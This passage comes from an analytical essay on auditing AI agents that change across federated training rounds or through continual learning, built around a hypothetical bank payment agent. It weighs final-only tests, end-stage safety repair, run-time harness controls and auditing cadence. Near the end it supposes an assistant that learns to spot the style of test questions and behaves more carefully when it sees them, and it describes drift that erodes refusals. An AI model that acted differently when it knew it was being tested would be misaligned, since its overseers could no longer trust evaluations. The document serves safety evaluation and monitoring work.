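An auditor who tested only the final weights would not find out what the unsafe versions did or whether any are still in use. If the banks used them, there may be wrong payments to reverse and customers to inform. The unsafe versions may also have written training examples for another model, or one bank may still be running an adapted copy from round 50.

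The history also helps the auditor decide what to test, since no auditor can test everything. If a batch of disputed invoices caused the rise to 8%, the auditor should include similar invoices in the final test. The agent from the uneventful run would have any weakness found that way too, but its auditor would have had less reason to look for it. The bad period also shows that this training process can produce unsafe versions, which matters if the banks plan another 100 rounds.

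So the middle period matters a great deal if those versions acted or left something behind, but only as evidence if they ran solely in a sealed simulation and the banks deleted them.

### Testing only the released version

One argument for a single test is that the banks' customers will deal with the released version, and auditing discarded versions takes effort away from it. The schedule described earlier, with small tests every round and ten full audits, used 80,000 runs. If the final agent completed that many runs without an unsafe action, the auditor could be 95% confident that its rate of unsafe actions was below about 0.004%. If it completed a full audit of 4,000 runs without one, the limit would be about 0.075%. The lower limit is a large advantage for rare but severe actions, such as emptying a customer's account.

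The objection holds if the intermediate versions never act outside a sealed environment and the system stops changing after the test. The banks could meet the first condition by using intermediate versions only for training.

Some developers have no such final version. Cursor's process collects users' responses, adjusts the weights, tests for regressions and deploys the result if it passes. Jackson and colleagues write that this can produce an improved model as often as every five hours. At that pace, a company would release four or five versions to users each day. They mention quality tests before each release but no safety audit of the kind the banks would need.

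### Repairing the model at the end

Ye and colleagues recommend their repair, a short round of extra safety training, "as the final step before releasing the LLM". The server needs only the combined model to do this, so the method works with secure aggregation. If one short step can correct whatever went wrong over 100 rounds, auditing each round seems wasteful.

But the repair is another training round and produces a new version. The auditor has to test that version, including whether it still completes legitimate tasks. Repair can therefore replace the audits during training, but not the one at the end. Repair also comes too late for clients that used earlier versions.

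This remains a good alternative to repeated audits for written answers in a federation that does not deploy its intermediate versions. It is unproven for payments and other actions. Repairing a federated agent and then testing its tool calls would show whether the objection extends to the banks.

### Enforcing safety at run time

The most ambitious alternative is to depend less on the model. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, a position paper from August, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the harness, the software around the model, should enforce safety. The harness controls which tools the model can use and what happens to its tool calls. Under their proposal, it would block dangerous actions before they happen and accept a task as finished only when there was evidence that a program could check.

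Before allowing a refund, the harness might compare the account number with the customer's record and look up the approval. Afterwards, it would require a transaction record from the payment system instead of relying on the agent's report that the refund went through. Each log entry would contain a code computed from the previous entry, so a later change to one entry would be detectable.

Such a rule, for example a limit of €500 per payment, applies equally to the agents from rounds 1 and 100, even if the training data changed. Ng and colleagues contrast this with safety training, which teaches tendencies from a limited set of examples and can fail without anyone noticing. They reviewed 52 publicly reported incidents from 2016 to January 2026 and judged that a working harness could have fully prevented 40 and reduced the harm in another 11. They also found only two of twelve agent systems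 that documented a requirement for evidence before a task counts as complete. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* likewise treats the harness as increasingly important for long-running agents.

The 40 cases are weaker evidence than they appear. Ng and colleagues already knew what had gone wrong when they judged whether some control could have stopped it, and it is easier to design a rule for a known incident than for a future one. They acknowledge that the survey shows a recurring pattern but doesn't prove what caused each case.

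Rules also work best on harms that someone can describe exactly. A program can compare account numbers, but it may not recognise a customer's complaint after an agent has summarised it. Ng and colleagues argue that separate controls combine reliably when each monitors a different kind of event. When controls share events, checking the combination can become exponentially harder in the worst case. This makes the leak between the records agent and the mail agent difficult to handle, because a control has to connect an internal message with a later email.

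Drift in an agent's behavior matters even when a control blocks most forbidden actions. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden payment in 2% of 10,000 risky situations, and a control blocks 99% of those attempts. Two payments get through. If training raises the attempt rate to 8%, eight get through. The control prevents nearly all the harm in both cases, but the remaining harm has quadrupled.

The harness can change too. In *Enmo Safety* (2026), the safety rules around the model evolve between rounds. The system allows seven kinds of update, filters out text that would weaken safety, and saves a snapshot so that operators can reverse any change exactly. These precautions are sensible, but auditors still have another component whose versions need testing. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume–Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that enforcement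 at any single layer is insufficient for deployed agents, though theirs is also a position paper.

Run-time enforcement is therefore a strong alternative to repeated audits for actions with clear rules, and the banks should probably pay for a reliable payment control before an audit after every round. They could then test less often, but they would still need audits to find out how often the agent relies on the control and what gets past it.

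### Costs and worn-out tests

Repeated audits under the earlier schedule take 80,000 runs, 20 times as many as one full audit. Spreading a fixed budget over many versions also makes each test less thorough, and Chen, Yan and colleagues found that SafeAudit covered more unsafe behaviour as its testing budget grew.

Old tests also lose value. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks that succeeded against one generation of Gemma also worked on another. If so few attacks carried over between training rounds, the auditor would have to search for new ones every round. Neighbouring rounds are much more alike than product generations, so more attacks should carry over, but nobody has measured how many.

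One response is to renew the tests automatically. In *AgenticEval* (2025), a team of agents turns policy documents into test cases, studies the model's failures and writes harder cases. Models complied with the policies less often over successive iterations, but the tests were getting harder, so a falling score did not mean that a model was getting worse. Automatic renewal therefore can't replace the regression set. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* adds that developers should not judge a new version by the same scores they used to select it.

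The objection holds against a full audit after every round. It is weaker against small regular tests with a full audit after a large change, but even that schedule is worth the money only if intermediate versions can do harm or if the results would change what the banks do between rounds.

### Systems with no final version

Some systems might one day learn continuously from their users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Evaluators test it before release, but six months later users have a different model.

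An assistant can become less safe even if nobody attacks it. Suppose it refuses a request, and the user replies that they are a security professional. Many such users are telling the truth, so the assistant learns that complying usually satisfies the user. Over thousands of conversations, it refuses less often. It might also learn to recognise the formal style of test questions and behave more carefully when it sees them.

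The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that the most advanced models do not yet learn continually at scale and may not for a long time. Cursor comes close, but it still produces separate versions and tests each one before deployment. The initiative also distinguishes learning in a model's weights from memory, which operators can inspect and delete. This distinction matters less for testing than for repair, since Shao and colleagues found that stored memories alone could greatly reduce an agent's refusals.

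A system that learns continuously has no final version for a one-time evaluation to examine. The initiative suggests limiting how far the system may move from its tested state and evaluating it again when it exceeds that limit. It also proposes logging what the system has learned, separating stable safety components from the parts that learn, and certifying the system continuously.

The banks would do better to limit movement by measuring the agent's behaviour rather than the distance between weights. For example, they could require a full audit if the agent's tool calls changed in more than 2% of a fixed set of scenarios. Distance between weights would be a poor measure because the weights can change without changing any answer, as in the hair-trigger proof, and one small step can change behaviour a lot, as in the experiment.

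Frequent testing creates another problem if the system learns from the tests how to pass them. The auditor can avoid this by copying the system, switching off learning in the copy and testing that. The result applies to the system as it was when copied, so the banks have to decide how many updates they will accept before testing a new copy.
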